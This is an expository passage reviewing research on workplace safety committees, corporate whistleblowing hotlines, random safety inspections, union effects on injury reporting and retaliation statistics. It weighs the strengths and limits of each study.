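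The Alliance was one of several funders of the research but had no right to review or veto the paper. Boudreau also checked senior managers' answers on other subjects against the Alliance's records and found no sign that the programme made them less truthful. Whether the results apply elsewhere is less certain. These buyers could stop doing business with a factory, and they were acting soon after a notorious disaster. However, the disaster may have made the control factories more careful too, which would have left less for the programme to improve.

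### Test reports to corporate hotlines

Like a safety committee, a hotline can exist only on paper. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires publicly traded American companies to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. A company's criminal fine can be cut by as much as 95 per cent if it had an effective compliance programme, which normally includes a hotline, at the time of the offence. Regulators have not usually checked whether the hotlines work, but Soltes (2020) did so in *Paper Versus Practice* by filing reports himself.

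An earlier version of the study, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), describes how Soltes sent nearly 250 firms four inquiries each, about manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each inquiry described possible misconduct and asked the firm what to do. He phrased them as requests for guidance because an outsider can see a reply but usually cannot see how an internal investigation ends.

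A fifth of the firms had at least one fault in their phone, web or e-mail hotline. Soltes found twelve kinds of obstacle, including disconnected phone lines, bounced e-mails and links to the wrong page. Someone who runs into a fault in one route can still use another, but a person who was already hesitant to report may not try again.

More than 90 per cent of firms replied promptly once an inquiry got through. They answered questions about harassment and discrimination as readily as questions about fraud and bribery, even though the legal requirement covers only accounting. Soltes concludes that critics exaggerate when they say companies routinely ignore their hotlines.

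Thirteen per cent of firms openly discouraged anonymous reports. Employers have an honest reason to do this, since investigators can resolve a complaint faster if they can go back to the person who made it. But firms were more likely to discourage anonymity if they had recent regulatory violations or characteristics that predict weak financial controls. Staff may therefore think retaliation most likely at the firms where there is most to report. Firms with predicted weak controls were also more likely to answer the bribery inquiry by saying that the conduct could go ahead, without asking for more information.

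A prompt reply from a hotline shows only that somebody reads the messages. Soltes quotes a forensic audit manager at ADT, a home security company whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. The manager said nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. An inquiry into one theft later found more than seven hotline calls about it, going back two years. The theft had cost the company over $100,000, and acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

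Of the five stages of resolving a concern, Soltes tested the second, reporting, and the very start of the third, investigation. His four inquiries gave firms nothing to fix and nobody to punish, so he could not measure fixes or retaliation. None of the inquiries concerned a physical hazard. He did not assign hotlines at random, so his comparisons between firms show only which features occur together. He recommends that investigators such as the FBI place similar test calls before prosecutors give a company credit for its hotline.

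### Asking about harassment without exposing who complained

Soltes could not see how many real employees never contacted the hotline. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) estimated the share of workers who stayed silent at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer whose senior managers wanted to improve their personnel policies. Heath, in a presentation of the same title, describes a phone survey of 2,245 workers at two of the manufacturer's plants. About 80 per cent of the company's workers were women, and over 90 per cent of its managers were men.

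Some workers were asked directly whether they had been harassed. For others, the survey used garbling, which randomly records some answers as complaints and corrects for this in the totals. The first column below gives the reporting rates under direct questions. The second applies the increases that Boudreau and colleagues found with garbling, and the third gives the share of complaints that direct questions would miss if every complaint made under garbling was genuine.

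| Type of harassment | Direct questions | Garbled questions | Missed by direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | about 5.9% | about three in four |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | about 6.7% | about three in four |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | about 14.4% | about three in ten |

These large percentage increases should be treated with some caution because they start from so few complaints. If half of the workers answered direct questions, only about 17 of them reported physical harassment. There was also no independent record of what had happened, so garbling could have encouraged some false complaints along with the true ones. Even so, the theory of garbling predicts an increase in complaints.

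The experiment also tested two other changes, which had much less effect. Interviewers who spent time building rapport did not get significantly more reports overall, although the effect may have differed between men and women. Leaving the worker's team out of the record did not significantly increase reporting either, and it made it impossible to calculate how harassment varied between teams. An employer who drops such details to reassure staff may therefore lose useful information without getting many more reports.

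In the team data, Boudreau and colleagues found that harassment was widespread, that it was not confined to a few managers, and that victims were often isolated within their teams. Isolation makes it harder for colleagues to protect one another by reporting together. It also means that an employer who acts only after several people complain about the same manager will miss many cases.

The experiment suggests that the committee trial may have understated workers' fear of punishment. When Boudreau's team surveyed workers in the control factories directly, fewer than 4 per cent said that management might punish someone for reporting an injury. If direct questions understate this fear as much as they understated harassment, the true share could be several times higher. However, the harassment survey covered a single company, and workers may find it easier to talk about a broken machine than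 about a manager's sexual conduct. The survey produced better information, but it does not show whether the company then stopped the harassment.

### Random inspections in California

Unprompted inspections do not depend on anyone having spoken up. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplaces that California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, had chosen for inspection at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Random selection matters because agencies often send inspectors to places with bad records, which could make inspections look useless or even harmful in an ordinary comparison.

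Levine (2012) told a committee of the US Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The researchers detected no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. Some of the reduction in injuries may reflect injuries that happened but were not recorded.

That qualification is needed because the injury data came from the workers' compensation system, as HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs* notes. The data omit injuries for which nobody claims compensation, and an inspection might lead a nervous employer to discourage claims. But minor claims are the easiest to discourage, so this should raise the average cost of the remaining claims. Instead, the average cost per injury fell by about 19 per cent. This suggests that serious injuries became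 rarer or less severe, although a few very expensive claims can change the average considerably.

The study covered only single-plant firms, according to Harvard's summary of the research (2012). The researchers estimated in Scientific American's *Job Killer?* that such inspections would save about $6 billion if businesses across the country had them, but that figure may not hold for larger or multi-site companies. A large company with its own safety department might gain less from a visit, and a company that can move dangerous work to another site might respond differently.

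The study shows that outside inspections can reduce injuries even when no one inside the workplace has reported a problem, but it doesn't show how. Employers may have corrected what the inspector found, managers may have paid more attention to safety generally, or staff may have become more willing to raise problems. The last explanation would support the theory that frequent unprompted visits protect people who report. To test it, researchers would have to count workers' reports, as well as injuries, before and after inspections.

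### Rare disasters, professional staff and people outside the workplace

Bangladesh required safety committees because of a disaster, but no worker in Boudreau's 84 factories died at work during her trial. Measuring an effect on disasters would take a far larger trial. Suppose that one factory in 1,000 has a fatal disaster each year and that a strong committee halves the risk. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, researchers would need roughly 47,000 factory-years in each group, enough for about 47 disasters in the control group. The Alliance's members bought from 600 to 700 factories, so a trial that split these factories evenly between the two groups would last well over a century.

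Researchers therefore use more common events as substitutes, which can be poor guides. In Boudreau's data, a factory's score on the floor inspection had almost no correlation with its recorded injuries (0.02) and only a weak one with clinic visits (−0.17, with slightly fewer visits at safer-looking factories). Better machine guards are weak evidence that a building will stand, and her trial found no clear effect on the building repairs most relevant to preventing another Rana Plaza collapse.

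The people in these studies also differ from engineers and scientists. The Bangladeshi workers in the committee trial had about six years of schooling on average, and an assessor could check many of their hazards in half an hour. A professional's concern may be a forecast or a disputed reading of test results, and a checklist can't settle either. Professionals may find it easier to get another job, so some will leave where a garment worker would stay, but a bad reference could make it hard to find other work in a small field. Soltes's inquiries about accounting and bribery come closest to professional work, but the researcher who made them had no career at the firm to lose.

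In both Bangladesh and California, researchers counted harm to workers. A sewing-machine operator who reports a missing guard risks retaliation, but she also protects her own hands. An employee who warns about a danger to patients, customers or neighbours may gain only a clearer conscience, so the same risk of retaliation is more likely to keep that employee quiet. The employer's incentives differ too, because fewer injuries at work lower compensation costs, while preventing harm to outsiders saves money only if a court or regulator would have made the employer pay for it.

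## Injury statistics on committees, unions and inspectors

Trials like those in Bangladesh and California are rare. Most researchers have instead compared the injury records of workplaces that already had a committee, a union or a recent inspection with those of workplaces that did not. These studies cover more places and years, but the groups often differed from the start and may also record injuries differently.

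The invented figures below are for two plants of the same size. The union plant has a third fewer injuries of every kind, but its workers are more willing to report the minor ones.

| | Non-union plant | Union plant |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries that happen | 60 | 40 |
| Share of minor injuries recorded | 40% | 80% |
| Minor injuries recorded | 24 | 32 |
| Serious injuries, all recorded | 6 | 4 |
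| Total recorded | 30 | 36 |

Only the serious injuries correctly show that the union plant is safer. Its recorded total makes it look 20 per cent more dangerous than the non-union plant. If the non-union employer also pressed staff not to claim, so that only 10 per cent of minor injuries were recorded, its total would fall to 12 and its plant would look three times as safe as the union plant.

Selection can also distort simple comparisons between workplaces. Dangerous workplaces have more reason to set up a committee, so committees can appear to cause the danger that prompted them. Following the same firms over time helps, but it can make committees look more effective than they are. A firm that sets one up after an unusually bad year will probably have a better year next, whatever the committee does.

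### A British estimate that did not hold up

For years, British officials and unions relied on *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) for evidence that committees work. It used a 1990 government survey that was apparently the first national data set anywhere to record injuries and safety arrangements for the same workplaces. Reilly and colleagues sorted 432 private manufacturing sites into eight groups. Sites in six groups had a committee, and these groups differed by whether the committee dealt only with safety or also with other matters, and by whether unions chose all, some or none of its worker members. The other two groups were sites with a worker representative but no committee, and sites where management alone handled safety.

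The government's 2000 workplace safety strategy cited the study as showing "over 50% fewer injuries" where there were union safety representatives and joint committees. In *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) point out that the original results were much weaker. Only three of the seven joint arrangements differed significantly from management alone. One of those three results was based on 13 sites, and another was for committees with no members chosen by unions.

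Nichols and colleagues then rebuilt the sample as closely as the published details allowed, getting 436 sites, and reran the analysis. The table shows the estimated injuries per 1,000 employees for management alone and for committees that dealt only with safety.

| Arrangement | Reilly and colleagues | Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Committee, unions choose all worker members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
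| Committee, unions choose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Committee, unions choose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

Most of the original gap came from the high estimate for management alone, which was twice the survey's average of 5.3 for all manufacturing. In the re-analysis, none of the three kinds of committee differed significantly from management alone. The likely reason is that the original model had 42 variables, or about one for every ten sites, and some industries had only a handful of sites. Small differences in how the two teams assembled the sample were enough to change the results.

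Nichols and colleagues also tried a simpler model, which combined all seven joint arrangements and compared them with management alone. It gave 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees with joint arrangements and 3.4 without. The standard error they report implies a range from about 29 per cent fewer injuries to 1 per cent more. The same model, applied to a 1998 survey with a broader definition of injury, gave only 0.7 fewer injuries on a base of 16.3, with a range from about 19 per cent fewer to 12 per cent more.

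Neither model accounts for selection. At the time of the 1990 survey, only workplaces with unions had a legal right to demand a committee, and danger may lead people to join a union. Nichols and colleagues addressed this in the 1998 data by replacing the actual presence of joint arrangements with a prediction from other characteristics, including average pay. The estimated benefit then became large and statistically significant, at 26 injuries per 1,000 with joint arrangements compared with 36 without. But the method requires pay to be linked to injuries only through unions and joint arrangements, which is doubtful because better-paid staff often do safer work. Both estimates are also far above the survey's rate of 16 per 1,000 across manufacturing.

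Other researchers who used the 1998 survey got conflicting results. One team found higher injury rates where a safety committee had no union-chosen members than where management acted alone. Another found that unions and joint arrangements were associated with more reported injuries and illnesses, which could reflect greater danger, more complete reporting or both. Nichols and colleagues conclude only that safety should not be left to management alone. Walters and colleagues reviewed a wider set of studies for Britain's safety regulator and agree that most favour joint arrangements, but they warn that the studies vary greatly in quality. The British surveys alone provide rather weak support even for Nichols and colleagues' modest conclusion.

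### What separates effective committees from paper ones

American and Canadian studies have also found little difference between workplaces with and without committees, but larger differences among workplaces that have one.

Boden, Hall and colleagues (1984), in *The Impact of Health and Safety Committees*, surveyed large manufacturers in Massachusetts and checked their records with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Among 74 unionised firms, those with joint committees had no fewer complaints to OSHA or citations for serious hazards than those without. The team then interviewed committee members at 13 firms. Where members thought the committee was effective, workers had made far fewer complaints to OSHA (a correlation of −0.81), and inspectors on routine visits had found somewhat fewer serious hazards (−0.58). The second correlation could be due to chance in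 so small a group.

Management's commitment very strongly predicted how effective members thought their committee was, but the number of members, the frequency of meetings and whether the union contract mentioned the committee did not. Serious citations tended to be more common at firms whose committees had more powers or reviewed more kinds of information. This may be due to chance, or firms with more hazards may give their committees more to do.

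Evidence from Ontario covers a longer period. *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees* (Lewchuk, Robb and Walters, 1996) used compensation records from 1976 to 1989 to track firms' lost-time accidents (those serious enough to keep someone off work). The records began before the province made committees compulsory. Accident rates fell significantly where managers and workers had some sympathy for running safety jointly. Where either side resisted, the new committees seem to have made little difference. Unlike the British surveys, the study could compare each firm's record before and after the change. But firms whose managers welcomed committees may have been improving safety in other ways at the same time.

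Since 1994, Pennsylvania has offered firms 5 per cent off their workers' compensation insurance for having a certified joint safety committee, rather than requiring one. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found that larger firms, firms without unions, firms in dangerous industries and firms with high injury rates were the most likely to join. To deal with this selection problem, they matched participants to non-participants that had looked about equally likely to join.

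Injuries fell no faster at participating firms than at the others. But many participants did not meet the programme's conditions, and those that complied well improved more than those that did not. Injuries did fall at firms that trained their committee members, as the programme required. The training may have caused this, or firms that train their committees may also be more likely to repair their machines. The finding about the programme as a whole is more secure, and it suggests that paying firms to have a committee, without checking what the committee does, does little to improve safety.

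Connecticut has required safety committees since 1995, and state officials visit workplaces to check on them. Morse, Bracker and colleagues (2013), in *Characteristics of Effective Health and Safety Committees*, surveyed 380 committee members at 176 manufacturing workplaces and compared their answers with compensation records. Injury rates were lower where the firm fixed problems faster, and higher where managers on the committee rated the workplace much safer than the hourly workers did. Managers or supervisors made up 89 per cent of the chairs who responded, so anyone who asked only the chair would usually have missed this disagreement.

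In this survey, workplaces that used outside training for committee members had no lower injury rates than others, which counts a little against training as the explanation for Pennsylvania. The Connecticut data do not establish cause and effect, though. Slow repairs may lead to injuries, but a plant with many injuries may also have more repairs to get through. Even an ineffective committee costs money, since the average committee took up about 1,170 hours of staff time a year, worth some $40,500.

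The most systematic attempt to combine such evidence is a review led by the Canadian public health researcher Annalee Yassi. Her team found 31 studies that met its criteria, according to the University of British Columbia's project page, *Joint Occupational Health and Safety Committee Systematic Review*. The team conducted a realist review, a method for explaining why a measure works in some settings and not in others, rather than averaging its effects. It started from the common view that a committee is necessary but not sufficient, and identified conditions for success, including adequate information and education for members. Realist reviews are good at generating explanations, but they share the weaknesses of the studies they draw on, and few of the studies in this one could rule out selection effects.

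### Unions and the reporting of injuries

Oregon made health and safety committees compulsory in 1991. *Are mandated health and safety committees substitutes for or supplements to labor unions?* (Weil, 1999) compared OSHA inspection records for the two years before and after the change. Enforcement became considerably stronger in union workplaces and only slightly stronger elsewhere, so the gap between them widened. Committees seem to have added to what unions could do, without substituting for a union in workplaces that had none.

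Weil measured enforcement rather than injuries, and union workplaces may have differed in other ways. Close union elections offer a cleaner comparison. A workplace where the union won 51 per cent of the vote probably resembled one where it won 49 per cent, so later differences between them probably result from the union. *Health and Safety Reps in COVID-19*, a study of British safety representatives, summarises work by the economists Aaron Sojourner and Jooyoung Yang that uses this method in the United States. They found that a narrow union victory led to more safety enforcement and more worker involvement in making complaints and in the inspections that followed. This is good evidence that unions help workers reach outside regulators, at least in workplaces where opinion was evenly divided, though more enforcement does not necessarily mean fewer injuries.

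American coal mines show why the choice of injury measure matters. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared union and non-union underground mines from 1993 to 2010. Union mines had substantially fewer deaths and traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, which are hard to hide, but they recorded more injuries in total. The most likely explanation, as in the invented example above, is that union miners had fewer serious injuries and reported more of the minor ones.

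A 2015 study of Ontario construction firms by the Institute for Work & Health, a research organisation in Toronto, found that union firms filed more injury claims overall than non-union firms, but 14 per cent fewer for injuries that led to time off work (Foster, 2015, *Unions linked to injury claims*). *The Union Effect*, from the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, gives a larger figure of 23 per cent, presumably from a calculation with fewer adjustments.

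GPMC Canada, which has an interest in unionised construction, reports in *Health & Safety in the Canadian Workplace* that the institute later repeated the study with 2012 to 2018 data on more than 58,000 companies. Lost-time claims were now 31 per cent lower at union firms. Workers Health & Safety Centre, a training body that Ontario's unions founded, adds that critical injuries were 29 per cent lower, and that union firms no longer filed significantly more claims for injuries that required no time off.

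Employers can avoid lost-time claims by assigning light duties, as some Ontario mining companies once did, so the gap in critical injuries is better evidence of a real difference in safety. It doesn't prove that unions caused the difference, since union contractors may take on different jobs and hire more experienced workers. The Institute for Work & Health's *Union firms have lower lost-time claim rates, study in ICI construction confirms* reports that the gap between union and non-union companies was widest, at 44 per cent, among those with at least 50 full-time workers, and about 25 per cent among those with five to 49. Unions may achieve more where there are enough people to staff committees and training, or large union and non-union contractors may differ more in the work they do than small ones do.

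Unlike some other studies, the Connecticut survey did not find that unions make a difference. Recorded injury rates were about 10 per cent higher at union workplaces than at non-union ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rates came from compensation reports, in which some employers had included injuries that caused no lost time. Franker reporting at union workplaces could therefore have hidden a real union benefit, but the data cannot show whether it did.

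### How much inspectors add

The evidence for inspections is stronger than the evidence for committees. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health and safety* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 recent publications from Europe and North America and pools the usable results with those of an earlier review. Inspected workplaces had a 25 per cent lower risk of injury than uninspected ones (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 43 per cent). They were also about a third less likely to break safety rules, although the confidence interval for that result narrowly includes no effect. Results for compensation claims were mixed, and none of the recent studies covered occupational disease.

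The 25 per cent figure is probably too high for a typical inspection. Inspectorates often choose plants with bad recent records, which tend to improve anyway. If a plant that averages 20 injuries a year has 30 by bad luck, is inspected and returns to 20, the one-third fall looks like an effect of the inspection in a before-and-after comparison. The randomised California study, which avoids this problem, found a fall of 9 per cent, within the pooled range. Another review that Schubert and colleagues summarise found that enforcement reduced injuries by only about 5 per cent over three years or more. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, and even a small percentage reduction matters across a whole economy.

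Inspections may also change behaviour at workplaces that inspectors never visit. In 2009, OSHA began to issue press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared the effects of cases just above and just below that threshold, which should otherwise have been similar. After a press release, other employers complied better and had fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid a costly reaction from their own workers. If so, publicity works partly because staff learn from it what to object to, and it should work less well where they have no power to object.

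Fear of an inspector may also help committees. Boden and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kochan, Dyer and Lipsky of committees in plants with members of the machinists' union. Committees made more recommendations, or won more changes to the plant, where the union thought OSHA was putting effective pressure on the employer. This finding rests on the opinions of union members, who may have thought better of OSHA because their committee was succeeding. *Uneven Protection at Work During COVID-19*, a study of Ontario, similarly concludes from later research that committees work best when members have union support, time for training and a clear way to take unresolved problems to an inspector.

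### The unions' case against relying on committees

Many unions support compulsory committees but object to treating them as a solution. Egarian (1990), a staff representative of an American communications union, makes this case in *Joint Committees*. She accepts that committees are good at finding hazards and educating people about them, but objects that they can only advise, and that management's commitment often weakens once it sees the cost of a recommendation. Workers who have been told that the committee will solve their problems then lose confidence in both the committee and the union, and become harder to organise.

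Her main example is a union of more than 57,000 professional and technical employees of New York State. In 1985 it negotiated more than 200 local safety committees, and the following year about 500 managers and 500 union members took a two-day course. Local managers still passed expensive problems up to a state office that "doesn't like to spend money", according to a safety specialist who worked for the union. The state spent less than a third of a $900,000 safety budget the union had won in bargaining. The union ended up filing about seven complaints a month with the state's safety inspectors over problems the committees had not fixed.

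In Massachusetts, a joint committee investigated asbestos and identified it as a danger to mechanics who worked on brakes. The committee organised training and wrote procedures, but managers said there was no money for equipment. The mechanics then refused to work on brakes. This forced management to act, and after four months it installed asbestos enclosures in every garage, for a little over $15,000, and bought hundreds of respirators.

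CUPE, Canada's largest public-sector union, goes further and calls the idea that workers and employers have a common interest in safety "simply false", citing rising numbers of deaths, injuries and diseases. Egarian notes that ten years after committees became compulsory in Ontario, serious lost-time claims had risen by more than 30 per cent and permanent disability claims by more than 100 per cent. These are weak arguments against committees, because claims also rise when more people have jobs or when workers become more willing to claim. Lewchuk and colleagues studied individual firms in Ontario over nearly the same years and found that committees did reduce accidents where both sides were willing. The New York union's reported injury rate also rose, but perhaps partly because a thousand people had learned to recognise hazards.

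Better data support part of the unions' case, since having a committee made no detectable difference on average in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania. It is less clear that a union determines whether a committee works. The British re-analysis found no advantage for committees whose members were chosen by unions, and the Bangladeshi committees improved under pressure from foreign buyers. A committee may sometimes work without a union if managers want it to, or if an outside body can punish them when it doesn't. Evidence from Oregon and from close elections suggests that unions have the clearest advantage in getting inspectors to act.

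Egarian also reports a warning from the union that represented Ontario's inspectors. The union said that once committees existed, the government cut the number of inspectors and had the rest send disputes back to the committees, which had no power to settle them. Bernard quotes a similar concern from the official advisory council behind the 1986 survey of Ontario's committees, which wrote that without training and proper integration into the workplace, a committee "leads not to self-regulation, but rather self-deception".

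Enforcement in Oregon rose after committees became compulsory, though only slightly in non-union workplaces, so committees do not have to weaken enforcement. Oregon and Ontario may have differed because of what each government did with its inspectors. No study has compared places that kept their inspectors after introducing committees with places that cut theirs, so the size of any loss in Ontario is unknown.

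## Records and surveys of reporting and retaliation

Studies of committees and inspections mostly measure danger to manual workers. Hotline logs, staff surveys and government agency files cover a wider range of workplaces, and they include fraud, harassment and discrimination as well as physical hazards. Each covers only one or two of the five stages, from someone noticing a concern to the reporter coming to no harm, so anyone who wants the whole picture has to combine figures about different people.

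### Hotline use and later lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from 2004 to 2017 at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. The reports came from NAVEX, which sells hotline systems. They treated a firm's system as more active if, among other signs, it received more reports, and then looked at the firm's later legal troubles.

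Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that an increase of one standard deviation in a firm's use of its internal reporting system was associated with 3.8 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 9.1 per cent less in total settlements. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average firm and one that uses its system more than five in six firms do. The link was stronger over three years. In Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch*, Welch also mentions fewer and lower fines.

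Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, found that firms with more hotline reports later faced fewer lawsuits. If differences in misconduct explained most of the variation in reporting between firms, those with more reports should have faced more lawsuits. The finding supports their argument that a board cannot infer from a rise in hotline reports that the company is getting worse.

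The researchers also see a high volume of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early. That may be right, but the study can't show that the reports themselves prevented lawsuits. Managers who welcome complaints may also take more care to obey the law, in which case the firm would have had fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. The more active systems tended to be at smaller, older and more profitable companies, which may have had less reason to cut corners. Measuring lawsuits a year later doesn't remove these differences, because they last for years.

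Lawsuits also measure trouble for the company, not for its staff or customers. Early warning lets a company repair a fault, but also lets it settle quietly with the one person who has complained. A large employer could test whether hotline use reduces problems by promoting its hotline at a random half of its sites and comparing how many problems outside auditors find in each half.

### How many people report, and how many say they suffered for it

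Hotline records omit people who stayed silent, so estimates of their number come from surveys. The best known are by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2021), a US membership and research body. It asks employees whether they saw misconduct, whether they reported it, and whether they felt that somebody retaliated.

In Corporate Compliance Insights' *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 69 per cent of US employees who had seen misconduct said they had reported it, then a record. The rate of retaliation had doubled in two years. The 2023 edition covered more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries, according to Jaeger. In that edition, 46 per cent of those who reported misconduct said they had faced retaliation, a figure that BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct* cites to show that the fear is justified.

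Ethisphere, which sells ethics assessments to companies, found a lower reporting rate. Its *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) draws on 1.2 million responses from staff at 98 companies and finds that half of those who witness misconduct do not report it. The two organisations surveyed different people in different countries, so the drop from 69 per cent does not necessarily mean that people have become less willing to report. Both figures also depend on what employees count as misconduct and on whether they count, for example, a remark to a supervisor as a report.

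What employees say they would do about misconduct is a poor guide to what they do. More than 85 per cent say they would report it, but fewer than half of those who see it do so, according to Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*. The main reason people give for not reporting is fear of retaliation, and another is doubt that the company would hold anyone responsible. In the simple model of reporting, these are a high *r* and a low *p*, respectively.

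Comparisons between countries are harder to explain. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's results for 2018, India had both the highest rate of reporting, at 82 per cent, and the highest rate of retaliation, at 74 per cent (PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey*). China had the lowest retaliation rate, at 29 per cent, and Russia had the lowest reporting rate, at 37 per cent. If fear of retaliation were the main influence on reporting, people should report less in countries with more retaliation. Perhaps people in different countries understand the questions differently, or perhaps retaliation becomes more common where more people speak up.

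These surveys measure retaliation as the reporter perceives it. Some employees will blame an ordinary bad appraisal on their complaint, and others will miss a promotion because they complained and never learn why. The results also depend on who answers, particularly in surveys that recruit whistleblowers through lawyers or campaign groups. Suppose 1,000 people reported misconduct and 200 of them suffered retaliation. If 60 per cent of those 200 answered a survey but only 20 per cent of the other 800 did, the respondents would be 120 people who suffered retaliation and 160 who did not. The survey would show a retaliation rate of 43 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

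### What employers conclude when they investigate

The newest large set of figures on the investigation stage is in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). It covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025, 82 per cent of them from North America. NAVEX sells the systems that collect these reports, so it has an interest in showing that the systems work. The benchmark leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year, which probably excludes many of the places where staff do not use the hotline at all.

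The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest figure NAVEX has recorded. It upheld, in whole or in part, 44 per cent of the allegations it ruled on, and took 28 days to close a case, up from 21 the year before. The share upheld varies a good deal by subject. The table pools all organisations.

| Subject of the report | Upheld in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% |
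| Health and safety | 64% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 46% |
| Harassment | 45% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

Retaliation is much harder to prove than a blocked fire exit, which an investigator can inspect, because it depends on a manager's motive. The employer is also judging its own conduct, and a finding of retaliation could help the employee in court. The 16 per cent figure therefore does not show that five in six complaints were unfounded.

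Retaliation complaints made up only 1.2 per cent of reports to these systems in 2025. If 46 per cent of people who reported something had suffered retaliation and complained about it through the same system, retaliation would have accounted for nearly a third of all reports. NAVEX counts only the main subject of each report, so it misses some complaints, and the survey figure probably includes slights that nobody would file a complaint about. But the gap is so large that most people who believe they suffered retaliation presumably do not report it to their employer.

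About 41 per cent of reports came through conversations, e-mails, letters and other routes outside the hotline and web form. Organisations that logged these recorded a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, while those that counted only the hotline and web form recorded 1.06. A board that sees only hotline figures may therefore miss more than half of what staff report. Employers upheld 60 per cent of reports from these other routes, compared with 39 per cent from the web and 33 per cent from the hotline. Face-to-face reports may be more accurate, or managers may log a conversation only once they know there is a problem.

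Employers upheld half of the reports from people who gave their names and about a third of the anonymous ones, which lends some support to the firms in Soltes's hotline test that discouraged anonymity. One reason for the gap may be that only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters at the median organisation returned to the system to answer questions or add details. People with solid proof may also be more willing to give their names. But 55 per cent of reports at the median organisation were anonymous, so if these medians can be combined, anonymous reports would make up nearly half of those upheld. An employer that banned anonymous reports would risk losing many accurate ones.

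A company can uphold a higher share of reports because its staff are afraid to report, although NAVEX generally treats a high share as a good sign. Suppose one company receives 100 reports and upholds 40. Another company of the same size, with the same problems, has frightened its staff so badly that only people with documents come forward. It receives 20 reports and upholds 14. Its rate of 70 per cent looks better than the first company's 40 per cent, but it never heard about 26 real problems.

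Australia's corporate regulator, which does not sell hotlines, also found large differences between companies in the share of reports upheld and the time taken to investigate (ASIC, 2025). Companies with better-developed whistleblower programmes generally received more reports per employee, which fits Stubben and Welch's interpretation of high report counts. ASIC also found that 14 per cent of companies had not assigned anyone to protect whistleblowers from harm, and 58 per cent had not asked staff in the past year about the programme or the company's openness to concerns.

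The outcomes that NAVEX highlights mostly concern the people at fault: training, discipline, dismissal or no action. Employers took no action on a smaller share of upheld cases than at any time in the past five years, but a company can uphold a report and dismiss a supervisor without fixing the unsafe machine. An investigator who asks only whether somebody broke a rule will also close a concern about lawful conduct as unfounded, even if the danger is real.

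### Whether a paid outside route empties the internal one

If outside channels draw reports away from internal ones, a channel that pays whistleblowers should draw away the most. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. It awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024) and more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

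The 2025 report does not give the share of these people who told their employer first, which would be the direct test. That share would be hard to interpret anyway, because award winners are unusual whistleblowers with unusually good evidence, and the rules give claimants a reason to say that they reported internally first.

That reason is weaker than it looks. The SEC does not require anyone to report internally, but it may raise the award percentage for those who do. Since December 2020, it has presumed that a whistleblower should receive the full 30 per cent if that is no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the claimant. A lone whistleblower in a case with penalties below about $17 million therefore usually has nothing to gain from going to the company first. The SEC also cut eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay, so waiting a long time for an internal answer could reduce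 an award.

Despite these incentives, internal channels get far more use. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, but two individuals sent about 12,000 of them. Around 3,000 tips, or 11 per cent, were about companies' disclosures and accounts. In roughly the same period, NAVEX's customers alone logged about 54,000 internal reports on accounting, auditing and financial reporting. The comparison is crude, because many of the internal reports would not interest the SEC and many tips to the SEC come from investors rather than employees. Still, it is some evidence that large rewards do not make most employees bypass the company.

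Stubben and Welch's data suggest the same thing. Welch told the FCPA Compliance Report that firms with more active internal systems had fewer whistleblower reports to regulators. This could be because people go outside mainly when internal channels fail them, or because well-run firms give their staff less to report. Neither comparison rules out that internal channels lose the few largest cases, where an employee with proof of a huge fraud might go straight to the SEC.

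### What happens to retaliation complaints

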